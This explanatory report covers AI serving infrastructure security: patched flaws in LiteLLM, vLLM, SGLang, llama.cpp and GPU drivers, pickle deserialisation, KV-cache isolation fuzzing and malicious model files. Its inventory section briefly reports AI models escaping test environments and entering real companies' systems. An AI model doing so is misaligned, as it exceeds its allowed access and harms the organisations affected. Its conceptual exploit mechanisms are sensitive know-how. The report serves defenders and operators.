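# Securing AI infrastructure: penetration testing, patching and decommissioning

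## What AI infrastructure consists of and what hardening means

AI infrastructure is the hardware and software that store, load, run and serve AI models. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the text passes through a chain of fairly ordinary programs before a model computes an answer. Like all programs, these have faults, and a fault in one of them can give an attacker the model, the users' conversations or the whole machine. Organisations look for faults by having testers attack their systems with permission, and they repair what the testers and others find. They eventually have to take a system out of service, often because nobody repairs it any longer.

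### Flaws, scores and fixes

One flaw from the spring of 2026 illustrates most of the vocabulary. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, a program that receives requests meant for AI models and forwards them. Each request carries a key, a secret string that identifies the caller, and LiteLLM looks up that key in a database. According to *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), versions from 1.81.16 to just before 1.83.7 pasted the key into the text of the database query instead of passing it as a separate value. A stranger could therefore send part of a query in place of a key and use it to read the database.

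The LiteLLM flaw is a vulnerability, meaning a flaw in design, code or configuration that lets someone break a system's security policy (the rules on who may read, change or use what). A CVE is a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and this one is CVE-2026-42208. A CVSS score rates the severity of a vulnerability itself from 0 to 10, regardless of where the software runs. OSV's *GHSA-r75f-5x8p-qvmc* (2026), a record in a public database of open-source flaws, lists two scores for the LiteLLM flaw, 9.8 under version 3.1 of the scoring rules and 9.3 under version 4.0. Dholakia and Jaffer, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, point out in *Security Update* that the practical impact on an installation depends on factors such as network exposure, database permissions and what the database holds.

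A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. In this case, the patch is version 1.83.7, which always passes the caller's key to the database separately from the query. A mitigation makes a vulnerability harder to use without removing it. For operators who could not upgrade at once, OSV (2026) gives a setting that turns off error logs. This blocks the route by which a stranger's text reached the query, but the query stays faulty until the operator upgrades.

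Remote code execution, the outcome defenders fear most, means that an attacker can run programs of their choice on a machine over a network. In early 2026, a flaw in vLLM, a widely used inference engine (the program that loads a model's weights and computes its outputs), allowed attackers to run commands on the server using only a link to a malicious video.

### One request, layer by layer

When an employee asks a company's AI assistant about an uploaded picture, the request goes to a model-serving system. This system consists of an inference engine and the gateways, caches, storage and machines around it.

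The first component is the gateway, which checks the caller's key, records the cost and picks a model to answer. Companies use LiteLLM to manage keys and spending in one place and to spread traffic across models, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*, which reports on another LiteLLM flaw that attackers were already using. Managing keys in one place is risky because one database may hold the company's credentials for every paid model service it uses. Anyone who steals them can run their own requests at the company's expense, which is called LLMjacking. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) lists this theft of computing time among the threats to the serving layer, along with stolen credentials and data leaking between customers. The matching defences are replacing keys regularly, limiting how many requests each caller may send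 and isolating customers from one another.

Behind the gateway, the inference engine turns the question and the picture into numbers and runs them through the model. It caches intermediate results to avoid recomputing them, and if the cache does not separate customers properly, traces of one customer's text can reach another. Anyone who controls the engine's process can read prompts and answers. The engine also copies the weights into GPU memory when the service starts and keeps them there until the service stops, which, as *CloakLM* (2026) notes, makes them an unusually stable target. The weights could also leak from the connection between the main processor and the GPU, which they cross unencrypted. *CloakLM* cites an earlier attack, Hermes, which rebuilt a neural network exactly from recorded traffic on that connection, without touching the GPU or the software.

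The engine relies on libraries for much of its work, from multiplying matrices to decoding images, which is where the vLLM flaw arose. NVD reports that in the affected versions, an invalid image caused an error in an image library, and vLLM returned that error to the sender with a memory address in it. Operating systems place a program's parts at random memory addresses so that attackers cannot predict where they are. The leaked address cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from about four billion to about eight. The attacker could then run code through a separate memory flaw in a JPEG 2000 decoder in the video libraries OpenCV and FFmpeg, a component few people think about when they install vLLM to serve a language model. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* describes the result as full compromise of the affected system.

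The libraries reach the GPU through its driver, a part of the operating system that runs with the highest privileges. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPUBreach* that the driver allocates GPU memory and sets up the tables that map each program to its own share, which keeps programs out of one another's data. An attacker who gains the driver's privileges can read other programs' GPU memory, including model weights, and may go on to take over the host. In May 2026 MITRE (2026), the organisation that runs the CVE catalogue, published an entry for a flaw of this sort in NVIDIA's Linux driver, with a CVSS score of 8.8. The flaw affects data-centre products as well as desktop cards. An attacker needs some access to the machine to exploit it, and can then use it to gain more.

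Operators usually pack the engine and its libraries into a container, a bundle that shares the host's operating system but is supposed to have access only to its own files. A cloud provider may run containers from many customers on one GPU machine. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit is a set of libraries that gives containers access to the GPU. In July 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported a flaw in every version up to 1.17.7, with a fix in 1.17.8. The cloud security company Wiz, which published an analysis of the flaw, warned that a malicious customer could get out of the container, take full control of the host, and steal or alter the data and models of every other customer there. Wiz estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments.

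The engine reads a model file from disk when it starts. Many attackers want to steal this file, but they can also use a malicious model file to break into the system. Operators often download model files from public repositories, and some file formats can contain code as well as numbers. For example, pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects, can run code while a file is being read. vLLM has a setting that prevents a model repository from running its own code. According to NVD, two files in vLLM ignored that setting from version 0.10.1 until 0.18.0, so a malicious repository could run code on an operator's machine even if the operator had explicitly disabled this.

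### Hardening

OpenSSF (2025), a foundation for open-source security, says hardening aims to minimise the attack surface (everything an attacker can reach) and strengthen defences. It also quotes a narrower definition from NIST, the US standards institute, which is eliminating a means of attack by patching vulnerabilities and turning off unneeded services. OpenSSF prefers the broad sense, which is also more useful for AI systems. Hardening here means reducing what an attacker can reach and what they gain if an attack succeeds.

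A default vLLM installation requires no password or key, as GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) points out, and the attack remained feasible even where the operator had switched on vLLM's optional key. An operator could have reduced what strangers could reach by putting the engine on a private network where only the gateway can reach it. The operator could also have limited the damage from a break-in by keeping cloud credentials off that machine and not running several customers' models on it. Neither step repairs the decoder. The second would not count as hardening under NIST's wording, because it eliminates no means of attack, but it determines whether a break-in compromises one server or the company's whole cloud account.

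### Infrastructure security and model security

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The harm is limited to what the model can write or do with any tools it has. An infrastructure flaw gives an attacker control of the machine, however well the model behaves. Retraining a model makes a jailbreak less likely to work, while a good patch fixes an infrastructure flaw for every input.

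Most published flaws in AI software have nothing to do with how a model behaves. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components that AI developers use. Five researchers labelled each one by hand and found that 116 related to large language models. In 41 of those, the attack required the model to do something. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, reached a compatible result from 295 security advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026. They found no new class of coding weakness specific to language models. The three most common weaknesses were long known: code injection (24 occurrences), command injection (22) and unsafe deserialisation (22), which means rebuilding program objects from a stream of bytes without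 checking where it came from.

These counts come from databases of software flaws, which seldom include jailbreaks, so they cannot show whether jailbreaks or break-ins do more harm. They do suggest that a competent security engineer who has never trained a model already knows most of the weaknesses in this software.

Some flaws involve both the model and the infrastructure. When a model wants to use a tool, such as a calculator or a search engine, it writes a request in a fixed format, and a parser in the inference engine converts that text into data a program can act on. CVE-2025-9141 is a flaw in vLLM's parser for such requests. Ma and colleagues class it among the 41 because the dangerous text comes from the model, so an attacker has to induce the model to write it, much like a jailbreak. But the damage happens in the parser, and fixing the parser prevents it whatever the model writes,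 which is a good reason to treat it as an infrastructure flaw.

### The size of the stack

To measure how much software an AI system involves, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) built a reference stack in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*. They listed the tasks an AI system requires, from collecting training data to serving answers, and used a language model to suggest open-source projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as a company's engineering blog, confirmed that somebody runs it in production. That left 48 projects, each fixed at a particular version.

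They then used each project's package manager, the tool that installs its components, to list the packages the project needs. The 48 projects depend directly on 4,664 packages. Tracing what those packages need in turn led to 11,508 transitive dependencies, which are packages installed only because another package needs them. The projects themselves contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the transitive packages add 309 million, nearly four times as many. These counts, about 392 million lines in all, exclude comments, blank lines and generated files.

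The figure overstates how much code some companies use. A company that only serves a finished model does not run the data-collection and training software, and any single request uses only a small fraction of the code. The figure is also too low in some areas, because Cesarano and Monperrus did not trace transitive dependencies for components in C and C++, the languages of much low-level AI software, and their graph of the stack leaves out GPU drivers, which load only when a program runs. The driver flaw and the JPEG 2000 decoder described above both involve the kinds of code that the count covers poorly.

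Nobody can secure 392 million lines of code by reading them. One person reading a line a second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 54 years. Operators therefore have to rely on others to find and publish most flaws. Their own task is to work out which published flaws affect their systems, which is more manageable but still hard.

### The need for an inventory

That task requires an inventory, a current list of what runs where and in which version. In May 2026, OSG (2026), a consortium for research computing, passed on to its members NVIDIA updates for GPU drivers and two pieces of inference software, Triton and TensorRT-LLM. A site without an inventory would first have had to search its systems for all three. Red Hat says that even working out which CVEs apply to an existing system is a significant task. The company sells help with this, but its point is fair.

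AI software makes the list harder to keep. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), which presents a scanner for AI systems, starts with the problem of identifying which AI software a machine is running, and in which version. Existing databases for recognising software cover AI components badly, and the components' version numbers are irregular. Containers add to the difficulty because a builder may stack one image on another and install packages at each step. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that no single file then declares everything inside the container.

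Some infrastructure, such as the environments used to test AI agents, is left off inventories because nobody thinks of it as production. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of one of these test environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described Claude models reaching the internet from other test environments and entering real companies' systems.

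Testing, patching and decommissioning all draw on this list, and each depends on the others. A penetration test, an authorised and time-limited attack on a real system, covers only the machines named in its scope, and its findings are of little use if nobody can patch the flaws. Patching stops at end of support, the date after which a maintainer issues no more security fixes. A test may still find flaws after that date, but the maintainer will not fix them. The LiteLLM flaw went through most of this sequence within weeks. Somebody reported it through the company's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, and LiteLLM released a fix before publishing the details. On 8 May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalogue, a list of vulnerabilities that attackers have already used, with a deadline three days later. NVD records the required action as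 applying the vendor's mitigations or, if there were none, stopping use of the product. Operators could do neither for a copy of version 1.82 that they had forgotten in an abandoned project.

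## Common vulnerabilities in model-serving software

An operator with an inventory can look up the published flaws in each engine. Many of the serious ones from 2024 to 2026 arose in one of three ways. Some engines accepted messages meant for their own components from anyone who could reach the port. Others mishandled hostile content, such as a picture or a link, in an ordinary request. In some, requests from different users interfered with one another because they shared memory and computing time.

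### Internal channels open to outsiders

A large model often does not fit on one GPU, so the serving engine runs as several processes, sometimes on several machines, that exchange messages. Many engines send these messages through ZeroMQ, a library for passing data between programs. Each process opens a socket that other programs can connect to over the network, and by default ZeroMQ does not check who is connecting.

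Python objects must be converted to bytes before they can travel between machines. Pyzmq, which lets Python programs use the ZeroMQ messaging library, has a function called recv_pyobj() that receives a message and rebuilds the object with pickle. Pickle can run code while it reads, so anyone who can send a message to such a socket can run programs on the machine behind it. In 2024 the company Oligo Security found this function in Meta's Llama Stack, a framework for building applications on language models, behind sockets that required no authentication (CVE-2024-50050). Meta fixed the flaw in version 0.0.41 by replacing pickle with JSON, which carries only data. According to Cyber Florida, a state cybersecurity centre, pyzmq's maintainers also added a warning to their documentation to use the function only with trusted sources.

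Oligo then found nearly the same code in five other engines and named the pattern ShadowMQ. By late 2025, the maintainers had responded in quite different ways.

| Software | CVE | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine the default and left the old one unrepaired |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | Added HMAC validation in version 0.18.2 |
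| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format |
| SGLang | None | Made incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None | None |

Replacing pickle with JSON or msgpack removes the danger, because decoding them does not run code from the message. With an HMAC, the sender attaches a code computed from the message and a secret key, and the receiver rejects any message whose code does not match. This blocks attackers without the key, but an intruder on a machine that holds it can still send valid messages.

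Oligo lists the vLLM flaw as a critical remote code execution vulnerability that vLLM fixed by switching engines. But in a description reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), the maintainers say they "decided not to fix this issue" because the repair was invasive and the old engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0. The flaw matters only when an operator uses that engine to spread one model over several machines. The secondary machines connect to the primary one and unpickle whatever it sends, so an attacker must first take over the primary machine or redirect traffic on the local network. The flaw therefore lets an attacker spread from one machine to the rest, but a stranger on the internet could not normally use it to get in. The maintainers' account is more useful to an operator assessing the risk.

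Oligo traced the copying by reading the source code. The vulnerable file in SGLang opens with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The copying Oligo documents starts with vLLM, so there is weaker evidence for The Hacker News's description of the Llama Stack flaw, which Oligo found first, as the root cause of the whole series. Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050*, its first report in the series, explains the resemblance more simply, as several frameworks misusing the same library.

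Oligo also searched the internet for the distinctive bytes that ZeroMQ sends when it opens a connection. It found thousands of sockets exposed to the public internet, some of them clearly on production inference servers. ZeroMQ has many uses outside AI, so the total can't be used to estimate how many AI servers were vulnerable.

Some operators exposed their model servers to the network without knowing it. A program chooses which of a machine's network connections to listen on, and the address 0.0.0.0 means all of them. vLLM's *Security* documentation page warns that traffic between machines is "insecure by default" and belongs on an isolated network. An operator could follow that advice and still be exposed. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* describes a vLLM service that moved cached data between machines and unpickled the messages it received. Even if the operator gave the service a private address,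 the PyTorch component it relied on listened on every connection.

### The same weakness in 2026

Researchers kept finding flaws of this kind after the earlier ones were publicised. In March 2026 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described two more sockets in SGLang that unpickled messages from anyone. One belonged to the module that generates images and video (CVE-2026-3059), the other to a system that runs part of the model on separate machines (CVE-2026-3060). Version 0.5.10 fixed both. The research group Antiproof had found the first flaw independently and, according to its paper *Three RCEs in SGLang*, reported it on 10 March, one day before Orca Security published it. Since two teams found the flaw in one week, it was probably not hard to find, and attackers could have found it too.

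More cases followed in other parts of SGLang. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), published in May, covers a scheduler that unpickled messages and listened on 0.0.0.0 by default. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), published in July, describes a pickle flaw in a socket in a backup system for large models. Neither flaw had a patch when CERT/CC published it. Two weeks later, CERT/CC reported that an attacker could bypass SGLang's filter for pickled data. The filter relied on a list of forbidden operations, an approach that fails if the list omits a dangerous one. The maintainers had begun to replace pickle with msgpack, but pickle was still the default at the end of July.

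NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM had a second case as well. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-24220* describes unsafe deserialisation of ZeroMQ messages in the product's server for generating images.

LightLLM, another open-source inference engine, had the same flaw on connections that did not use ZeroMQ. It can use separate machines to process the prompt and generate the answer (prefill-decode disaggregation). A master node coordinates them over WebSockets, which keep a two-way connection open between programs. According to VulnCheck's *LightLLM <= 1.1.0 PD Mode Unsafe Deserialization RCE*, the master passed whatever it received to pickle without authentication. This became CVE-2026-26220 in February 2026. In September, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) listed the same weakness in LightLLM's configuration server, in versions through 1.2.0. The server passed the first message a client sent directly to pickle. Both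 flaws have a CVSS score of 9.3.

### A memory error on an open port

A llama.cpp flaw from November 2026, CVE-2026-137567, looks much like the LightLLM ones from the outside. llama.cpp is a C and C++ engine that many people use to run models on their own computers. Its optional RPC server lets one machine hand part of the calculation to another. Faisal (2026) explains in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* that this server listens on port 50052 and has no authentication. A stranger who can reach the port may be able to run code, and the flaw has a score of 9.8.

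A flaw in llama.cpp's RPC server lets an attacker crash the server or take control of it. Clients can request that the server copy one tensor, a block of numbers, onto another. The server should first check that the data fits inside the destination, but it skips this check when the destination has zero elements. The copy then overwrites memory used for something else, and the attacker can choose where the data lands. The flaw affects only hosts that run the RPC server on builds from b11450 onwards, and llama.cpp's maintainers fixed it in build b12658, released on 24 November. Nobody had reported an attack by 27 November.

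Pickle worked as designed in LightLLM, and the mistake was to use it on messages from strangers. The llama.cpp messages contained only numbers, but the program handled them wrongly. Switching to a data-only format would therefore fix the LightLLM flaw but would not prevent one like that in llama.cpp. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159* describes an earlier example in llama.cpp's RPC server, where a function that rebuilt tensors from incoming messages skipped all its bounds checks if one field was zero, which let a stranger read and write the server's memory. Closing the port to outsiders would have stopped them from exploiting any of these flaws.

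### Hostile content in ordinary requests

An operator cannot close the port that receives customer requests, and some program in the stack has to interpret what those requests contain.

The vLLM video flaw, CVE-2026-22778, combined two mistakes, the more dangerous of which was a heap overflow in the JPEG 2000 decoder. The heap is memory that a program reserves as it needs it. A decoder reserves part of the heap for the unpacked picture, and a malicious file can make it write past the end of that part. If the neighbouring memory holds the address of the next instruction to run, the attacker can replace it with an address of their choosing.

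But the attacker has to know a useful address, and a wrong guess usually just crashes the program. According to NVD, the second mistake, the memory address in vLLM's error message, left only a handful of guesses. An attacker would therefore send the invalid image first, then the video link. Without the leak, the overflow would mostly have let an attacker crash servers, and the leak alone would have revealed little of value.

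The flaw existed in vLLM from version 0.8.3 until 0.14.1, and only servers that offered a video model were open to the full attack. According to GitLab, vLLM's optional API key did not prevent the attack, because one vLLM route processed the content before checking the key. Action1, a company that sells patching software, says version 0.14.1 removes the memory details from error messages. This blocks the first step of the attack. The overflow was in OpenCV and FFmpeg, so an operator who uses those libraries elsewhere has to update them separately.

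Hostile content can be as simple as a negative number. llama.cpp's web server accepts a number that sets how much old text to discard when a conversation exceeds the model's limit. OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026) records that the server never checked whether this number was negative. A negative value made the server write outside its memory once the conversation reached the limit. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8.

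Server-side request forgery is an attack on a server that fetches addresses on behalf of its users. Many chatbots accept a link in place of an uploaded picture, and the serving engine downloads the picture. An attacker can instead supply an address inside the company's network. The attacker's computer cannot reach that address, but the server can, and internal services often accept requests because they come from the same network. The attack is a particular worry on cloud machines because they can usually query a metadata service, an internal address that may return temporary credentials for the company's cloud account.

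In July 2026, CERT/CC published CVE-2026-15974, a flaw in the SGLang engine, along with five other vulnerabilities. SGLang did not check image links in chat requests, so an attacker could use a link to reach internal metadata, secrets and services, and to read files on the server.

The vLLM attack also used a link, but the harm came from the video it led to. Updating the decoder does not prevent request forgery, where the harm comes from the address itself and the file may not be an image at all. The engine has to look up the IP address behind a name and refuse the request if that address is internal, since an attacker can register a harmless-looking name that leads to a private address. A firewall that restricts which machines the engine can contact is a useful second barrier.

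### The KV cache

Some flaws come from how an engine shares memory among users, so they don't require hostile content. The most important shared memory is the KV cache.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, each layer of the model compares the current position with all the earlier ones. For each earlier token, it uses a key, which is a list of numbers that determines how much attention the token gets, and a value, which is a list of numbers that the token contributes. Token i, with key kᵢ, gets a weight proportional to exp(q·kᵢ/√d), where q is the current position's own list of numbers and d is the length of that list. The layer's result is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

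The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the engine computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. Otherwise it would have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. The cache takes up a lot of GPU memory, so vLLM divides it into blocks. According to PyTorch, each block holds 16 tokens and takes about 64 KiB. When one request finishes, the engine gives its blocks to another. Two prompts that begin with the same text can share the blocks for that text. The engine also batches requests, computing the next token for many users at once.

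A mistake in this bookkeeping can give one user's request a block that still contains another user's data. The software may not crash, because the block still holds valid numbers. The model then processes the wrong data and continues to produce fluent text.

### Fuzzing a server with timed requests

Fuzzing means giving a program many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. Conventional fuzzers alter a file or message piece by piece and wait for a crash. They are good at finding broken image decoders, but they would rarely detect that a valid request had corrupted another user's answer. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a fuzzer built to find such failures.

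GRIEF takes as input a trace, which is a list of valid client actions with a time for each. A trace might send one request, send a second three milliseconds later and cancel the first while the second is still running. GRIEF changes traces by shifting the times, adding or removing actions, or joining parts of two traces. It can also combine traces deliberately, for instance by filling the cache with one and then sending a burst of requests from another. While the server works, GRIEF monitors delays, memory use and events in the KV cache to choose which traces to develop further.

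Each request has a label that fixes the text of its prompt. GRIEF can therefore send the same prompt once to a quiet server and once to a busy one, and attribute any difference in the answers to the server.

After every trace, GRIEF checks for timeouts, stalls, slow first tokens, damaged answers and cache memory that the server never released. If a check fails, GRIEF treats the trace as suspect and replays it with the model set to always pick the most likely token. If the replayed answer matches the original, GRIEF dismisses the case. Otherwise, it finds the first token that differs and compares how likely the two candidates were during the replay. Tiny rounding differences can change which token is picked when two are almost equally likely, so GRIEF also dismisses the case if the original token was among the top candidates and its log-probability was within a set tolerance of the new one.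 A larger gap counts as evidence of a fault in the server. In some serving modes, GRIEF also inspects the cache blocks directly and reports an anomaly only if at least two-thirds of reruns reproduce it.

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, using a model with half a billion parameters. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities. Developers confirmed ten of them, and two received CVE numbers. The paper's summary table lists only 13, though its confirmed cases add up to ten.

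| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Total | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or broken isolation | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Throughout, the attacker is an ordinary customer who sends valid requests through the documented interface. They cannot choose a victim or dictate the victim's answer.

The slowdown is the clearest result. Eight clients sent normal requests to a vLLM server, and the median wait for a first token was 12.1 milliseconds. Then one attacking client began sending a particular kind of valid request, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. Zhao and colleagues report a 1,361-fold increase, although the ratio of their two medians is about 1,550. Speeds returned to normal when the attacker stopped.

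Zhao and colleagues traced the operating system's activity and found that it repeatedly suspended the loop in vLLM that assigns work for all users, while the GPU sat idle between tasks. The attacker's request created extra CPU work in that shared loop, which slowed every user's requests. The other clients were therefore not simply queueing behind an expensive request, and fairer queueing inside vLLM would not have helped, because the part of vLLM that manages the queue was not running.

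GRIEF found the crash in about two minutes. It involved LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adapt one base model to different tasks. A burst of requests for the base model and two adapters, sent when the cache was nearly full, caused SGLang to keep an incorrect record of which adapters it had loaded. The process then stopped itself. Each request was harmless alone, and the server kept answering normally for a short time after the burst, so an engineer would find little in its logs to explain the crash. Replaying GRIEF's saved trace crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds.

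### Contamination or rounding

To test for corrupted answers, Zhao and colleagues switched to a larger model with eight billion parameters and gave it school mathematics problems. They ran each problem alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request designed to disturb the cache, ten times each. In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 15 from her mother. The model correctly answered 87 when the problem ran alone. Alongside the disturbing request, it left out the friend's 24 and answered 63 every time, and the server reported no error.

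Zhao and colleagues describe this as contamination of one user's request by another's. The bug was assigned the identifier CVE-2026-7141. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, marks it as disputed in an update of 25 August and notes that a proposed patch did not fix it. The entry also quotes a third party who offers a harmless explanation. vLLM groups requests differently depending on when they arrive, and different groupings can run different GPU routines, which round their results differently. A small rounding difference early in an answer can change the rest of it. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) still listed the flaw as disputed on 28 October, with a low severity score of 2.9.

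One of the paper's tests fits this explanation fairly well. Zhao and colleagues replaced the text of the disturbing request with two unrelated texts, and the wrong answers stayed bit-for-bit identical. They conclude that an attacker cannot steer the victim's answer or read text out of it. But if another user's data had entered the calculation, different data should have caused different errors. If the cause were rounding, only the grouping would matter, and the same grouping should give the same wrong answer.

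There is also evidence against rounding as the explanation. The answers did not change when the other request was a normal one, even though the server was still handling two requests at once. GRIEF's replay check is also designed to throw out near ties. At least one vLLM contributor, ranjitkumar5-at-acm-dot-org, blames stale data. In *Zero recycled KV cache blocks for FullAttentionSpec*, the contributor reports that vLLM did not wipe used cache blocks before giving them to new requests on most models, and proposes that it should.

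vLLM has a setting that makes results independent of how it groups requests. Repeating the experiment with that setting on would go a long way towards settling the matter, since rounding errors should disappear and stale data should not. Someone who relies on the answer gets a wrong number of baby outfits in either case. For an operator the difference is large, because rounding would mean that no data had crossed from one customer to another. The dispute concerns one bug of the 15, though it is the one behind the paper's most alarming demonstration.

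The slowdown and the crash do not depend on the answer to this question. Zhao and colleagues point out that they used a small model on a fast GPU, so the server was not already overloaded. It is less clear how much harm the same requests would do to a commercial service, because such services often limit what each customer may send and the study did not test any.

### Why these flaws recur

Oligo attributes these flaws to copied code, and it has good evidence for SGLang and Modular. Copying has spread other flaws too. In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, a study of ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, Tokarev and Itach (2026) examined a sample Android app that the project supplied to guide developers. One part of the app could free memory that another part was still using. Tokarev and Itach report that developers had copied the sample into dozens of projects. llama.cpp has since replaced the sample,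 but this does not fix the copies.

Copying does not explain every case. SGLang's new sockets in 2026 were part of new features and appeared months after Oligo published its findings. LightLLM's two flaws of 2026 involved neither ZeroMQ nor recv_pyobj(). Developers probably keep using pickle because it is the quickest way to send a Python object between programs and works perfectly in testing. Oligo also says that documentation rarely warned developers about functions like recv_pyobj(), and that AI coding tools tend to repeat common patterns.

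Sarathi-Serve, llama.cpp's RPC server and TensorRT-LLM were all built on the assumption that only trusted machines would connect to them. That is reasonable on a closed research cluster, but not when someone runs the same software on a rented cloud server with the default settings. Another explanation is that companies put research code into production. This fits Sarathi-Serve, a research framework that Microsoft left unpatched, and llama.cpp's RPC server, which the project's own documentation calls a "fragile and insecure" proof of concept that should never run on an open network. It does not fit TensorRT-LLM, which is a product of one of the world's largest technology companies and had the same flaw twice.

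Fast development explains other vulnerabilities in the record. In SGLang, they came with new features for image generation, splitting a model across machines, and backing up very large models. In llama.cpp, build b8492 fixed the earlier flaw in the RPC server, and the November flaw in the same server first appeared in build b11450. The fixes for the two flaws are more than 4,000 builds apart. At that pace, an audit is soon out of date. Fast development doesn't explain the video flaw well, though, because the worst part of that flaw was in a decoder for an old image format.

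The projects also differ in how well they handle vulnerability reports. Meta and Modular moved quickly after Oligo contacted them. SGLang's maintainers did not respond to CERT/CC about the flaws it published in May and July. Tokarev and Itach could not complete the disclosure process with llama.cpp's maintainers, and on 1 June 2026 five of the ten flaws they had found were still unpatched. They eventually published their own patches. SGLang and llama.cpp are free software that many companies depend on, but a company that reports a flaw to such a project cannot assume that somebody there has time to fix it.

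Batching and memory reuse better explain the bugs GRIEF found. Engines do both on purpose because GPUs are expensive. An operator can avoid most of the risk by running a separate engine for each customer, but every engine then needs its own copy of the model's weights in GPU memory.

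## Model files that can run code

An attacker who cannot reach any of an operator's ports can still publish a malicious model and wait for the operator to download it. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, hosts millions of them, and anyone can upload one. Many of these files use pickle, so loading one can run an attacker's code, just as unpickling a message from an untrusted sender could in SGLang and LightLLM.

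### A pickle file as a program

A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object. Python runs them in order with a small interpreter called the Pickle Machine. It keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile that instructions can add items to or take items from. Most instructions only create something simple, such as a number or a piece of text. But one kind imports a function by name from any Python package on the computer, and another calls that function with arguments from the stack.

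Both have a legitimate use. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, give the example of a library that keeps a model's weights in a separate file. The library's author registers a function that reads this file, and pickle writes a call to that function into the saved model. In outline, the pickle contains four steps:

```
IMPORT   read_weights_to_tensor
PUSH     "layer1.dat"
CALL     the function, with that file name
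STOP     and return the result
```

Python does not check whether the function has anything to do with models. An attacker can name a function that runs operating-system commands and replace the file name with a command. The command runs at the CALL step, before the program has a model to use. The rest of the file can still rebuild a working model, so the victim may notice nothing.

Security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011. They later found pickle files on Hugging Face that steal credentials or give the attacker a command line on the victim's machine. The format remains in use partly because PyTorch, the main library for building models, uses it. PyTorch often wraps the pickle in a ZIP archive with a name like pytorch_model.bin, which doesn't show that the file contains a pickle.

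### How common pickle still is

Hugging Face released a replacement, safetensors, in September 2022. As Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, a safetensors file begins with the size of its header, followed by the header, which lists in JSON the name and type of each block of numbers. The rest of the file is the numbers. The format has no instruction for importing or calling anything.

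Two surveys of Hugging Face differ widely on how common pickle files still are. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found them in 44.9% of 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Users downloaded the repositories containing pickle more than 2.1 billion times a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar popularity threshold and found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of 10,023 repositories, or 9.3%.

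Most of the gap probably comes from the age of the repositories. Kellas and colleagues included popular repositories of any age, and many of the older ones predate safetensors, so their survey shows what people were using. Qin and colleagues included only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, which shows what developers have recently published. New models seem to have largely moved to other formats, but older ones may still be in use.

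The download figure also needs care because it counts downloads of repositories, not of pickle files. About 1.7 billion of the 2.1 billion downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, and many of those users may never have loaded the pickle. The other 400 million or so were from repositories that offered only pickle, so users had no choice. Qin and colleagues' count of files averages about ten per affected repository, so a few repositories with many saved versions could account for much of it.

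Some popular projects also use pickle. The new repositories with pickle files include one from OpenAI with 7.2 million monthly downloads. Kellas and colleagues also found developers who adapted a large language model published in safetensors and then added a pickle file recording their training settings.

### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch has an option called weights_only, which limits a pickle file to a short list of permitted functions and classes. If the file refers to anything else, loading stops with an error. PyTorch introduced the option in version 1.13 and switched it on by default in version 2.6.

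The list is too short for many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format, and 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one file that weights_only would refuse. Users downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. A user can add functions to the list but has to work out which ones are safe. Some library maintainers turn the protection off. Flair, a library for analysing text, does so in its own loading function, so its users lose the safeguard without choosing to.

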